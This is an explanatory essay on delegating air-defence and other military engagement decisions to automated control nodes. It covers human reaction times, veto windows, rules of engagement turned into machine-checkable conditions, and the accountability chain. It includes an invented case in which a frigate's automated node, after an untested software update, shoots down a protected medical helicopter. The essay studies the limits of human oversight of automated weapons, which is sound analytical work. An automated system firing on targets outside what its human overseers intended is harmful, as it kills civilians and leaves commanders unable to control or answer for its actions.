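# Delegating military decisions to automated control nodes at speeds no human can match: accountability and the limits of human direction

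## What is an automated control node, and what is delegated to it?

Some military engagements end before a person can perceive them, and armed forces have let machines handle part or all of such fights for decades. US Navy ships have carried Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends them against incoming missiles, since 1980, according to the Navy's fact sheet *MK 15* (2021). Once a sailor switches Phalanx to automatic, it finds, tracks and fires at targets without anyone approving each one. Newer software does related work for whole networks of radars and launchers. People decide in advance what these machines may attack, where and for how long, and then turn them on. How much people can still direct the machines after that depends partly on engineering, but deciding who is accountable when a machine attacks the wrong target is a matter of law and ethics.

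An automated control node is a computer, with its software, that receives sensor data and has the authority to commit weapons, jamming or other effects. ("Effects" is the military word for whatever a force does to a target, from destroying it to blinding its radar.) The term is descriptive and has no official standing. A console that only displays radar data is not a node because it lacks this authority. The same machine can be a node only some of the time, depending on whether it has that authority. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) describes how a person normally controls the Phalanx gun directly, and the operator turns on the automatic mode when more threats arrive than a human can track.

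### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is one use of force, or of some other effect, against one target. It begins with the decision to commit and ends when the effect reaches the target. It is part of a longer sequence, which *JP 3-60* (2018), the last public edition of the US military's joint targeting manual, divides into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In plainer terms, these steps are detect, identify, track, select, commit and assess.

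| Step | What has to happen | What a machine can take over |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notice something that may be a target and judge whether it merits a closer look | Searching, raising the first alert |
| Identify | Establish what the object is and exactly where, and estimate how long it will stay open to attack | Comparing shape, emissions and friend-or-foe replies with known types |
| Track | Follow the object without a break; after losing it, go back and identify it again | Following many objects at once |
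| Select | Check the target against orders and law, estimate harm to bystanders, match a weapon to it, approve the attack | Ranking targets, pairing them with weapons and, given the authority, choosing them |
| Commit | Send the order, fire, and keep checking the identification throughout | Timing the shot, firing, guiding the weapon |
| Assess | Judge whether the attack worked, and perhaps attack again after a miss | Judging the hit, firing again |

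The fourth step is the most demanding. Under *JP 3-60*, it includes reviewing the target against the law of war and the rules of engagement (a force's orders on when it may shoot), checking it against the no-strike list, estimating collateral damage and giving approval. According to the manual, this can take a lot of time. But when the system that spots a target can also attack it, selection and commitment may go ahead with much less coordination and approval.

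Phalanx applies that short cut to the whole sequence. The U.S. Navy lists its functions as search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment. But evaluating whether a radar track is a threat involves much less than the manual's fourth step. Nobody consults a no-strike list or estimates collateral damage between the gun detecting a missile and firing its first round. People have to do that work earlier, when they set the criteria for firing and judge that those criteria are safe to use in that stretch of sea on that day.

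### Tasks and decisions

A node can take over every step, but a machine that works on a step does not necessarily take a decision away from someone. Under the US Department of Defense's policy directive on such weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a weapon is only semi-autonomous if the operator keeps the choice of targets. The machine may still acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize the selected targets, time the shot and guide the weapon to its target.

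*Armaments Center's new automated fire control proves ability to defeat drones* (Barth, 2026) describes Army software that uses a vehicle's sensor feeds to keep a remotely operated gun aimed at a small drone while the vehicle is moving. A gunner who picks out a drone and leaves the aiming to such software delegates only a task, because the software may miss but does not choose the target. A sailor who switches Phalanx to automatic goes further and delegates a decision, because the radar data and firing criteria then determine whether the gun fires and at what.

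The Department of Defense distinguishes a person's decision from a machine's by how specific the operator's choice of targets was. An operator may select a group of targets, but it must be a discrete group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, rather than a general class, such as one model of aircraft. An order to attack four particular bombers therefore keeps the decision with a person, while an order to attack any anti-ship missile that enters a sector delegates it to the machine, even if the order is sensible.

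Some functions are hard to classify as either tasks or decisions. If eight missiles are coming in and a ship has time to engage five, ranking them determines which three go unengaged, even though ranking looks like a task. Identification is even harder to classify. If the screen labels a track hostile and the operator approves the attack because of that label, the operator has formally made the decision, but the label largely determined it.

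### In, on and out of the loop

The person's role is usually described by their position relative to a loop. A human *in the loop* must approve each engagement. A human *on the loop* can stop engagements that the machine starts. A human *out of the loop* can neither approve nor stop engagements while the machine acts.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the fire-and-forget missile as an example of the first. A person identifies the target, and the missile guides itself there. Phalanx in automatic mode, with an operator standing by to switch it off, is an example of the second. For the third, Horowitz imagines an air-to-air missile for use where communications have failed. A commander has authorised force and an operator launches the missile, which then turns on its seeker and uses image recognition to look for a target. No one can overrule it after launch.

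The first and third examples are more alike than their labels imply. Once a fire-and-forget missile is in the air, its operator may have no more power over it than over the imagined one, though a person has already picked its target. The label "on the loop" can also overstate human control, since someone who is free to press a stop button may not have time to press it.

Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, suggests abandoning the loop language for autonomous weapons because it implies a constant supervision that even ordinary weapons have never had. Horowitz would rather speak of the human judgement that goes into authorising force. The objection has some merit, because people use "the loop" for both a single shot and a whole operation, and a commander who approved the mission is in the loop for the operation but not for the shot. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger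 Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report from June 2026, gives an example of this ambiguity. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, and the revised doctrine describes a future move from systems in which humans initiate actions to systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". That is a move from in the loop to on it. Yet a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". The two statements can both be true if the critical decision is the one to send the force out. For a single engagement, however, the three terms are clear enough, and they identify who could have stopped the shot, which is what an investigator would want to know first.

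### One gun or a whole network

The computer in Phalanx aims and fires one gun, which physically limits the harm its mistakes can cause. The magazine holds 1,550 rounds, enough for about twenty seconds of firing at 4,500 rounds a minute, and the gun cannot hit anything beyond its range.

In *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires*, Williams (2026) describes the US Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) as technical director of the Army office that manages it. IBCS merges data from many sensors into a single air picture and works out which weapon on the network best suits each threat, partly to save the most advanced interceptors for the hardest targets. If part of the network fails, the data take another route. When a sensor detects an enemy launch, IBCS calculates where the missile came from and where it is going, and the result goes to defensive and offensive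 systems for "automated engagement or rapid-human decision".

The "or" in that phrase matters because IBCS is a control node, and a powerful one, only if engagement is automated. If a human makes the final decision, it is a very fast advisory system. The Army has so far only prototyped the step from defence to counterstrike, in tests. But IBCS already differs from a single gun, because an error in a shared air picture can reach every launcher that draws on it, including launchers far from the sensor where the error began. However, several sensors tracking the same object may catch a mistake that a single radar would have made.

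### Is the software the weapon?

In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argue that the software commanding drones can itself be an autonomous weapon system. The Pentagon defines such a system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". This definition depends on what the human still does, whatever form the machine takes, yet people apply it to the drone or missile. In a modern force, software above the drones can combine sensor feeds, assign targets and determine what to strike and when. If that software can do the selecting and engaging, it meets the Pentagon's definition. Bondar and Mande want the definition to cover any such agent, whether it sits in a munition or commands one.

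Bondar and Mande's main evidence comes from Ukraine, where drones fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone and connects them through Delta, battlefield software that began in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas. This shows that the connecting software matters a great deal, but not yet that it makes the lethal decision. By CSIS's own account, a typical strike by a single small drone takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to engage. Bondar and Mande write that the software will "eventually" carry autonomous decisions from detection to attack. Their argument is strongest for systems now in development and for networks like IBCS when they run in automated mode.

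The change of definition would matter in practice because the directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that "are not weapon systems", and a developer could try to place software without a warhead under either heading. Once the software counts as an autonomous weapon system, the Department of Defense requires realistic testing against an adversary who adapts, a legal review and, for many systems, approval by three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A substantial change to the algorithms, the mission or the intended targets can require fresh approval. This last rule would probably have the greatest effect, because software changes much more often than weapons do, and Williams presents fast software development as one of the strengths of IBCS.

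For a warship's air defences the effect would be smaller. The directive exempts operator-supervised systems from the senior approvals when they defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attack, as long as they target objects and not people. The exemption expressly includes "networked defense", which suggests that its drafters had more than single munitions in mind. A network that defends a base would stay exempt, but it would have a much weaker claim to the exemption if it went on to strike the enemy launcher by itself.

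It is unclear how broad the definition should be. CSIS would include any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which is wider than the definition that Bondar and Mande propose. Read literally, it covers intelligence software that only suggests targets to an analyst. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions over rewriting them. The CSIS paper also urges the United States to experiment with autonomy now, before a war forces the question, so its proposal is not a call for restraint. But Bondar and Mande seem right on the narrower point of where the decision is made. If a network sends a drone to the wrong building and the drone flies there perfectly, an inquiry that examines only the drone will miss the network's error.

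### Authority and responsibility

When a commander lets a subordinate decide certain matters in the commander's name, the commander still answers for the result, and the subordinate answers to the commander. An automated control node can't be held accountable in this way. Engineers can examine its records and rewrite its code, but nobody can discipline it or put it on trial. Giving a node authority that a junior officer used to hold therefore removes one accountable person from the chain of command and leaves the others with more to answer for.

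The revised US targeting doctrine holds commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of operations in their area, and for compliance with the law of war, whatever automated tool they use, NDTV reports. Horowitz takes the same view of a commander who sends out autonomous aircraft to hunt enemy bombers. Both positions address who ought to answer for an operation, but they don't settle whether a court could convict the commander, since criminal liability also depends on what the commander knew and intended.

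Much of what commanders answer for comes from international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of war, and three of its rules bear directly on control nodes. *Distinction* requires the parties to a conflict to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. *Proportionality* forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. *Precautions in attack* requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not lawful or that the harm would be excessive. The main treaty text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which the United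 States has signed but not ratified. Even close allies differ over the wording of these rules. The United States entered a reservation to the definition of distinction in NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*.

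## Which engagements are too fast for a human decision?

People can fulfil the duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful only if they have time to do so. Whether they do depends on how long the engagement lasts and how long a person needs to respond. Psychologists have measured human speed well for simple tasks, but much less well for the kind of judgement a ship's officer must make.

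### How long a person takes

Even the simplest human response takes about a fifth of a second. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, had 1,469 adults press a button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The average response took 231 milliseconds, or 213 after the team subtracted the delays in the monitor and mouse. Noticing the bull's-eye took about 130 milliseconds, and moving the finger took most of the rest. Response times varied little with age.

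Participants in that experiment did not have to choose between responses. In a companion test, *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* (2015), nearly the same group pressed one button for a blue letter P and another for a blue F, an orange P or an orange F. Their average response time rose to 550 milliseconds, and they pressed the wrong button about 6.5 percent of the time. They were slower to reject a letter that shared the P's colour or shape than one that shared neither. Air-defence operators' hard cases also involve close resemblances, such as a friendly aircraft flying the sort of course an attacker would.

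Understanding an unfamiliar scene takes far longer. Much of the evidence comes from self-driving cars, where a driver who has been reading or watching a video must suddenly take the wheel back. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) cites an analysis of 520 takeover cases in which the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, though the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers take much longer than the average, so a car designed around it would give them too little time.

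These figures also measure only the time until the driver first deliberately steers or brakes, which may be before the driver has understood much. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, cite an experiment in which people watched video clips of traffic. Viewers' knowledge of the other cars' positions levelled off after 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgement of relative speeds was still improving at 20. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* summarises experiments in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning and most safely with seven, but understood the situation best with 16 to 30.

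A trained watch team knows its equipment and expects trouble, unlike a distracted motorist. But it sees symbols on a console where a driver sees a road, and it has to work out whether a distant object is hostile. In *Integrated Ship Defense*, Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey (2001), who worked at the Johns Hopkins laboratory that helped to design the US Navy's automated ship defences, put a manual engagement decision at typically 15 seconds. They were arguing for automation and give no measurements to support the figure, but a later account from combat is at least consistent with it. In *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*, Nieberg (2024) quotes the commander of a destroyer that spent months shooting down Houthi weapons in the Red Sea. The commander said that dealing with a ballistic missile took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish.

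The *Carney*'s crew had to answer three narrow questions in that time: whether the missile was inbound, whether their weapons could reach it, and whether anyone was out on deck. Finding out whether a silent aircraft is an airliner, however, can take minutes if the crew has to call it by radio and wait for an answer.

### The veto window

The *veto window* is the time a person has left to stop an engagement after the equipment has used up its share:

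veto window = time available − (sensing delay + display delay + stopping delay)

The time available runs from the moment a sensor could first detect the object to the last moment at which a stop order would still spare it. The sensing delay can be long because many naval radars rotate, scanning the same patch of sky only once every few seconds, and the computer needs several detections to confirm a track. The display delay is the processing time between the sensor and the screen. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) describes planned software that fuses many kinds of data about such threats. The Pentagon wants results on the screen at most five seconds after the data arrive, and preferably within two. A ship's own console should be faster, since it has less data to merge. The stopping delay is the time between the operator's command and the weapon's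 response.

A person can veto an engagement only if the window for stopping it is longer than the time they need to reach a judgement. That takes much longer than the fifth of a second needed to press a button. Reaction time alone is the wrong measure, because an operator who pressed "stop" by reflex at every alert would in effect be turning the weapon off.

A human must approve an engagement before the last moment at which firing is still useful, but can sometimes veto it after the weapon has left, depending on the weapon. Nobody can recall a burst from a gun, but some interceptors home on radar energy that the ship reflects off the target, and they lose their guidance if the ship stops transmitting.

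### A missile over the horizon

A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the waves so that the curve of the Earth hides it for as long as possible. RF Essentials' *How do I calculate the radar horizon for a surface-based radar* gives the formula for the distance at which it comes into view. With the Earth's radius filled in, and enlarged by a third because the atmosphere bends radar beams slightly downward, the formula reduces to

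distance in km ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. For a radar 20 metres up and a missile at 5 metres, the distance is about 28 kilometres. A missile at 290 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that in some 95 seconds. At 1,000 metres per second, roughly three times the speed of sound, it takes 28.

Weather changes these numbers. Layers in the air can trap radar beams near the surface and carry them well past the normal horizon, as RF Cafe's *Radar Horizon / Line of Sight* mentions. But during one Navy trial that Prengaman and colleagues describe, the same effect brought back echoes from several hundred miles away, which appeared on the radar as if they were close and caused many false alarms. The example Prengaman and colleagues give is less favorable to the ship than the one above. With a horizon of 10 nautical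 miles and a missile that covers half a nautical mile per second, the ship has 20 seconds. A 15-second manual decision would leave five seconds for everything else.

Even at 28 kilometres, the faster missile leaves the operator barely enough time to decide. Suppose the ship must destroy the missile at least 3 kilometres away to avoid being hit by debris, and an interceptor needs about four seconds to reach that distance. The missile gets there just under 25 seconds after it crosses the horizon, so the ship must launch by about 20 seconds. If the radar needs four seconds to form a firm track and the display needs one more, the operator has 15 seconds left. That is the typical manual decision time, so there is no margin and no time for a second shot. The same calculation for the slower missile leaves about 75 seconds, which is enough to think, fire, and fire again after a miss.

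In the slower case, an officer has ample time only if the missile arrives alone. If twenty arrive together and one officer takes them in turn, the 95 seconds allows less than five seconds for each, before subtracting any delays. Twenty of the faster missiles would allow 1.4 seconds each. Several officers could divide the missiles among themselves, or one could approve firing on all twenty at once. Under the Pentagon's directive, that single approval would count as a human choice of targets, since twenty particular missiles are a discrete group. But the officer would not have examined any track individually, even if one was a stray aircraft.

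Prengaman and colleagues also supply the arithmetic that explains why a ship cannot afford to wait. If each shot has a chance *p* of stopping a missile, and the ship has time for *M* shots at each of *N* missiles, then

chance of stopping them all = [1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*]^*N*

If *p* is 80 percent and *N* is twenty, a ship that fires three shots at each missile stops the whole raid about 85 percent of the time. With two shots the chance falls to 44 percent, and with one it is about 1 percent. The formula treats every shot as independent and equally good, which real shots are not, and few ships could fire sixty interceptors in a minute and a half. Even so, it suggests that an approval step long enough to lose the defenders one round of shots can roughly halve their chance of coming through unhurt.

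For this reason the Navy made an automatic mode a basic requirement of the system that Prengaman and colleagues describe. They acknowledge that this mode risks a false engagement "with little or no time for intervention". Better equipment has not removed the problem, because the Earth's curvature still limits how far a ship can see. A taller mast helps a little, but an aircraft or another ship with a view beyond the horizon helps much more, provided its data arrive in time.

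### A rocket fired at a vehicle

On land, the distances are shorter. A rocket travelling at 300 metres per second hits a target 100 metres away in a third of a second. A crew member would need two-thirds of that time just to press a button on seeing the flash, and one who had to choose between two buttons would still be choosing when the rocket struck.

Armies therefore fit some vehicles with *active protection systems*, which detect an incoming rocket or missile and destroy or deflect it just before it hits. Dean (2024), in *Active protection systems*, describes how they work. Trophy, the Israeli system on many tanks, tracks the projectile by radar and works out whether it will hit. Only if it will does Trophy detonate a plate that sprays small penetrators into the projectile's path. The French Diamant starts its intercept in under a tenth of a second. Rheinmetall, a German manufacturer,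 claims 560 microseconds for its StrikeShield. A rocket travelling at 300 metres per second moves about 17 centimetres in that time.

Even a good crew has no time to veto an interception here, so the remaining human choices come earlier. Leonardo DRS's *Trophy Active Protection System* says that users can set protection zones to suit a deployment, which matters because soldiers often walk beside tanks. Detecting a missile farther away gives the crew more time. Dean gives 1.5 kilometres as the detection range of another system, Iron Fist, and a missile starting from there at the same speed would take five seconds to arrive. A crew might use that time to shout a warning or move. Five seconds is still short for deciding whether to intercept, though there is usually little to decide when an object is heading straight for the vehicle.

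### Where microseconds are literally meant

Military writers often describe combat as happening at "machine speed" without specifying how long particular events take. In a few settings, the relevant unit is the microsecond, a millionth of a second.

Electronic warfare is the clearest example. A radar measures distance by timing an echo, and radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so an echo delayed by one microsecond makes the target appear 150 metres too far away. EMSOpedia, an online encyclopedia of electronic warfare, lists "pull-off" of range, velocity and angle among the ways a ship deceives a missile's seeker. To pull off the range, a jammer copies the seeker's pulse and sends back a stronger version, then delays each copy a little more than the last. The seeker follows the false echo away from the ship. An officer can order or forbid this deception, which may last seconds,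 but no officer could time the pulses.

Mistakes in this domain usually do less damage than a mistaken missile launch, so the designers of ship defences tolerate more of them. The scheme that Prengaman and colleagues set out lets the system launch decoys in error once in a classified number of hours. Errors in automatically firing defensive missiles must be a hundred times rarer.

Some decisions in computer networks must also be made in microseconds. On a link that carries ten billion bits per second, a full-sized packet of 1,500 bytes passes in 1.2 microseconds, so a filter that inspects every packet has to keep that pace. Most decisions in network defence are far slower. A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that human review has become too slow to keep up with attackers, but its evidence is measured in days and hours. It cites an industry tracker of the average time between the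 disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it. That average fell below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026, and is projected to reach one minute by 2028. A person can read and approve a proposed patch in a day. Reading it properly in one minute would be difficult, so people might have to approve classes of repair in advance. Defenders are under real pressure to match an opponent's pace, but even one minute is far longer than the microseconds available to a packet filter.

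The third setting is the inside of a fire-control loop, the cycle in which a computer measures a target's position, predicts where it will be and corrects the aim. StrikeShield's 560 microseconds and the gap of about 13 milliseconds between Phalanx's rounds belong here. These are steps within an engagement, and nobody would want a person to approve each one. Because a slow engagement can also include fast computer steps, a manufacturer's reaction time is a poor guide to how long a person has to decide.

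### Lasers are slower than light

High-energy lasers take much longer to do damage than the weapons in the microsecond cases. Their light crosses a kilometre in about 3 microseconds, but they work by heating the target, and heat takes time to build up. Melting a hole 5 centimetres wide through 2 millimetres of aluminium takes roughly 10 kilojoules. If the metal absorbs a quarter of the light, a 40-kilowatt beam delivers that in one second and a 5-kilowatt beam in eight. Haze, a shaking beam or a tumbling target would lengthen these times, because the light has to stay on one spot.

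That range of power is realistic. In *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) describe an American anti-drone laser that comes in versions from 5 to 40 kilowatts. They point out that such a weapon must hold its beam on each target for seconds before it can turn to the next.

The dwell gives a human supervisor time to veto a shot after it has started. An operator who recognises a friendly drone halfway through can switch off the beam and may still save it. But the beam has to engage a group of drones one at a time. At five seconds each, twenty drones need 100 seconds of beam time, and the last one in the queue may be the first to arrive, so the order of targets matters more than any single shot.

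### Do hypersonic missiles leave no time?

Commentators tend to assume that hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre, leave no time for thought. A typical example, Federal News Network's *The missile defense race* (2026), states that understanding, confirming and acting against such weapons "must happen almost instantaneously".

By the horizon formula, a hypersonic glider at an altitude of 40 kilometres comes into the line of sight of the same 20-metre radar at about 840 kilometres. At 2 kilometres per second, it takes seven minutes to arrive, which is more than four times the warning from the subsonic sea-skimmer and fifteen times the warning from the supersonic one. The glider's height affects the warning time more than its speed does. Identification should also be easier, since almost nothing civilian moves that fast except spacecraft and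 debris falling from orbit.

The seven minutes are an upper limit. Even with line of sight, a radar may lack the power to pick out a small object at 840 kilometres, which is one reason for putting sensors in space. A manoeuvring weapon can also hide its destination until late in its flight. Ballistic missiles also fly high and fast, and their flights can last minutes, yet the *Carney*'s commander spoke of nine to 20 seconds. Nieberg's report doesn't explain the difference. Some of the flight may have passed before the ship had a firm track, or before the crew could tell that the missile was coming at them. A commander has minutes to decide only if somebody detects the weapon early and passes the data on quickly. Federal News Network is right that a few lost seconds can matter at the end of an engagement, but it is wrong to treat the end as the whole engagement.

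The number of simultaneous launches is a better argument for automation than speed. Gopalaswamy and Dant make this argument about Golden Dome, the US programme to put missile interceptors in orbit. An orbiting interceptor can reach a rising missile only while the missile's engine burns, and only if its orbit happens to bring it within range. A single launch might leave a person time to decide, but in a large attack hundreds of launches would need interceptors in the same short period, with "no time for a human decision on each shot". The programme's manager has therefore described a sliding scale, with a human in the loop for everything in peacetime and more automation as the threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant object that this leaves open who decides when to increase the automation.

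### Three classes of engagement

Sorted by what a person can do in the time, engagements fall into three classes.

| Class | Condition | Examples | What can change the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to approve | A yes can arrive before the last useful moment to fire | One subsonic sea-skimmer; a high-flying hypersonic weapon that sensors pick up early | Late detection, or many targets at once |
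| Time only to veto | The defence can't wait for a yes, but a no can still arrive before the effect | One supersonic sea-skimmer; a laser working through a group of drones | A weapon that nobody can stop after firing |
| Time for neither | The engagement ends before a person could judge it | A rocket from 100 metres; jamming pulses; packet filtering | Greater distance or earlier warning |

The middle class is the least stable. The supersonic missile is in it because an operator who insists on approving the first shot loses the chance to fire a second. If the ship relies on its gun, the same missile moves to the third class, since the operator can do nothing about rounds already in the air. A window that is long enough in theory makes a veto possible, but tired or trusting operators may not use it.

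The classes describe engagements, so a single weapon can move between them in an afternoon. *Warfare* (2026) groups Phalanx with Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, as systems for situations where human oversight is "impossible or impractical". Oversight is impossible when a gun such as Phalanx fires at a supersonic missile in the last seconds of its flight. It may be only impractical when rockets are fired at a city tens of kilometres away, because they are in the air for much longer but many come at once. More operators or better displays could help people oversee the response to many rockets, but they would not help with a missile seconds from impact.

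*Human-controllable AI* (2025) suggests reducing the speed or scope of an automated system until people can supervise it. That remedy fails against an incoming missile because the attacker sets the pace. It makes more sense when the node's own side chooses when to act. A network such as IBCS can calculate where an enemy missile came from within seconds, but the defenders do not have to hit the launcher that quickly to survive. If a person takes a few minutes to check what else is parked beside the launcher, it may drive away, and a commander may consider that missed opportunity a serious loss, but the same delay against the missile could lose the defenders their ship.

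## How can a commander decide in advance what a node may do?

When nobody has time to approve a shot, a person can still decide before a target appears that a node may act if stated conditions are met. This is called *pre-authorisation*. Air-defence forces do it in four steps, starting with orders in ordinary language and ending with numbers that a computer can compare with radar data.

### From orders to numbers

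Governments and senior commanders begin by issuing rules of engagement, which military lawyers review. A rule might allow a ship to fire without warning at any aircraft or missile that shows hostile intent. An officer can apply that rule, but a computer can't, because no sensor measures intent. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the US Army's research laboratory, adopt a list of conditions for human control that requires someone to explicitly define and validate the rules of engagement and the mission's targets and restrictions. To meet that requirement, someone must define "hostile intent" in terms of things a radar can measure.

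The air-defence commander gives each area a *weapons control status*. Under *hold*, crews may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under *tight*, they may fire only at aircraft they have identified as hostile. Under *free*, they may fire at any aircraft they have not identified as friendly. Crews may therefore fire at an unidentified aircraft under free but not under tight.

The crew then chooses an operating mode. Aegis, the combat system on US Navy destroyers, has several, ranging from manual control to a fully automatic setting called Auto-Special. Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system, has a semi-automatic mode that keeps the operator in the loop and an automatic mode that does not. John Hawley, writing for the think tank CNAS (2017), describes a discontinuity between the two modes. Hawley once asked an engineer at the main contractor where the automatic mode's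 firing logic came from. The engineer said it came from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for shooting down ballistic missiles. Few other things in the sky look like a warhead falling from space, but Patriot also has to deal with aircraft, many of them friendly or civilian.

The last element is the conditions themselves, which Aegis crews write as *doctrine statements*. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) describes these as if-then rules that sort radar tracks by position, altitude, course, speed and how close the object will pass to the ship. The rules also use the object's reply to *identification friend or foe* (IFF), a radio challenge that friendly military aircraft answer with a code. Before a deployment, the crew obtains data on the threats in the region and writes statements to match, and should update them when the ship moves to another region. If a track looks like an incoming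 missile, Aegis can select a weapon and launch it without human help.

Other systems need fewer conditions. Iron Dome has a completely autonomous defensive mode, according to *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*. Its computer predicts where each rocket will land and ignores those heading for open ground, so people mainly have to decide which ground to defend. Phalanx uses preset firing criteria, and Trophy needs little more than a test of whether the projectile will hit the vehicle. The number of conditions depends largely on what else is in the air. Almost nothing except a weapon would fly at a tank at 300 metres per second, but there may be airliners flying near a destroyer.

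A crew can write rules using only the fields that the designers provided. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the American advocacy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is deployed. Aegis is a partial exception, since its crews rewrite their statements from one region to the next. But if the software has no field for "hospital ship nearby", a captain cannot add that condition at sea.

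In practice the US Navy does not let Aegis fire its missiles by itself. Its doctrine statements, which are if-then rules, require an operator's permission, and a keyed switch physically disables the launchers. Montgomery, a Navy commander, thinks this practice could lose a ship, and opens with a fictional destroyer that waits for permission and has less than five seconds left when the crew hears the alarm. The operators Montgomery interviewed did not trust Aegis to run with a human only on the loop, supervising rather than approving each shot, partly because they did not understand how doctrine statements interact. Each rule is easy to read by itself, but a captain who approves dozens of overlapping ones without knowing which takes priority may have authorised something quite different from what they intended.

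### A frigate, a sector and two hours

An invented case shows how the steps fit together. A frigate is guarding a strait against anti-ship missiles and propeller-driven attack drones. The captain allows the ship's air-defence node to engage automatically in one sector for two hours, under weapons tight. At 15:12 a helicopter taking two patients to a hospital ship appears from behind a headland 12 kilometres away. It is transmitting a civil transponder code that is on the fleet's list of protected aircraft.

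| Field | The node may engage if | The medical helicopter |
|---|---|---|
| Sector | Bearing is 040 to 110 degrees, range under 15 km | 075 degrees, 12 km |
| Time | 14:00 to 16:00 | 15:12 |
| Speed | 40 to 1,200 metres per second | 70 |
| Altitude | Below 300 metres | 150 |
| Heading | Course will pass within 2 km of the ship | Will pass at 1.5 km |
| Identification | No friendly military reply, and no civil code on the protected list | Sends a listed code, which the node no longer checks |
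| Ammunition | Two interceptors per track at most, eight in all | None fired yet |

Two days earlier, a software update had disabled the check of civil codes. The program records the missing result as "no listed code", so the helicopter meets every condition. The node classifies it as hostile and launches an interceptor half a second later, slightly less time than volunteers in the laboratory needed just to choose between two buttons. The interceptor carries its own radar seeker, so nobody can call it back, and it destroys the helicopter.

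If the captain had written the rule for missiles alone, with a minimum speed of 200 metres per second, the helicopter would have been safe whatever the software did. Widening the speed range to include drones left only the transponder check to distinguish a rescue flight from an attack. The ship also didn't need to fire so quickly at a slow track, since a drone flying at 70 metres per second would have taken nearly three minutes to cover 12 kilometres. The captain could have kept automatic fire for fast tracks and required approval for slow ones, at least until too many drones arrived at once.

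The update also changed the weapons control status in practice, though nobody had changed the order. Weapons tight requires crews to identify a target as hostile before firing. The node did this by elimination, treating a low track closing on the ship as hostile if no protective reply came back. A missing reply is some evidence of hostility if the node is checking for replies. Once it stopped checking, it was firing at civil aircraft that nobody had identified as hostile.

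Several people had made decisions by then:

| When | Who | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| Six years before | The node's designers | Which fields a rule can contain, and that a missing check counts as a missing code |
| Five months before | The government and its military lawyers | That ships may fire without warning at missiles and drones closing on them |
| Nine days before | The contractor and the naval office that certifies software | To release the update after testing it on missile tracks only, with no mention of transponders in the release note |
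| Two days before | The frigate's technical officer | To install the update without repeating the identification tests |
| 06:00 that day | The task group's air-defence commander | To set weapons tight and put the helicopter's code on the protected list |
| 13:40 | The captain | To approve the rule, the sector and the two hours |
| 14:00 | The watch officer | To switch the node to automatic |
| 15:12 | Nobody | The node classifies the helicopter and fires |

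None of these people decided to attack a helicopter, and one of them had taken steps to protect it. Air defences have shot down real airliners, and *Meaning-less Human Control* examines three of these cases. Navies do take precautions against software faults. *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025) reports that the laboratory that tests Aegis tells the fleet about known defects so that crews can work around them, but this helps only with faults that somebody has found.

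Limits on time and ammunition reduce the damage from faults nobody has found. Suppose protected flights cross the sector at random, once every four hours on average. The chance that at least one crosses in *T* hours is 1 − e^(−*T*/4), which is about 39 percent for two hours and 95 percent for twelve. If the node has eight interceptors and may fire up to two per track, it can shoot down at most four aircraft when it fires two at each, or eight when it fires one.

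### What the rule leaves out

Every field in the frigate's rule is something a sensor or a clock can measure. The captain wants to know whether the object is attacking the ship, and the fields are only clues to that. The clues work for the objects the rule's author had in mind. For anything else, such as a runaway balloon or an ultralight with a lost pilot, the rule still returns a yes or a no. A careful author can have the rule refer anything unusual to a person, but must then define "unusual" by measurements such as speed and altitude too.

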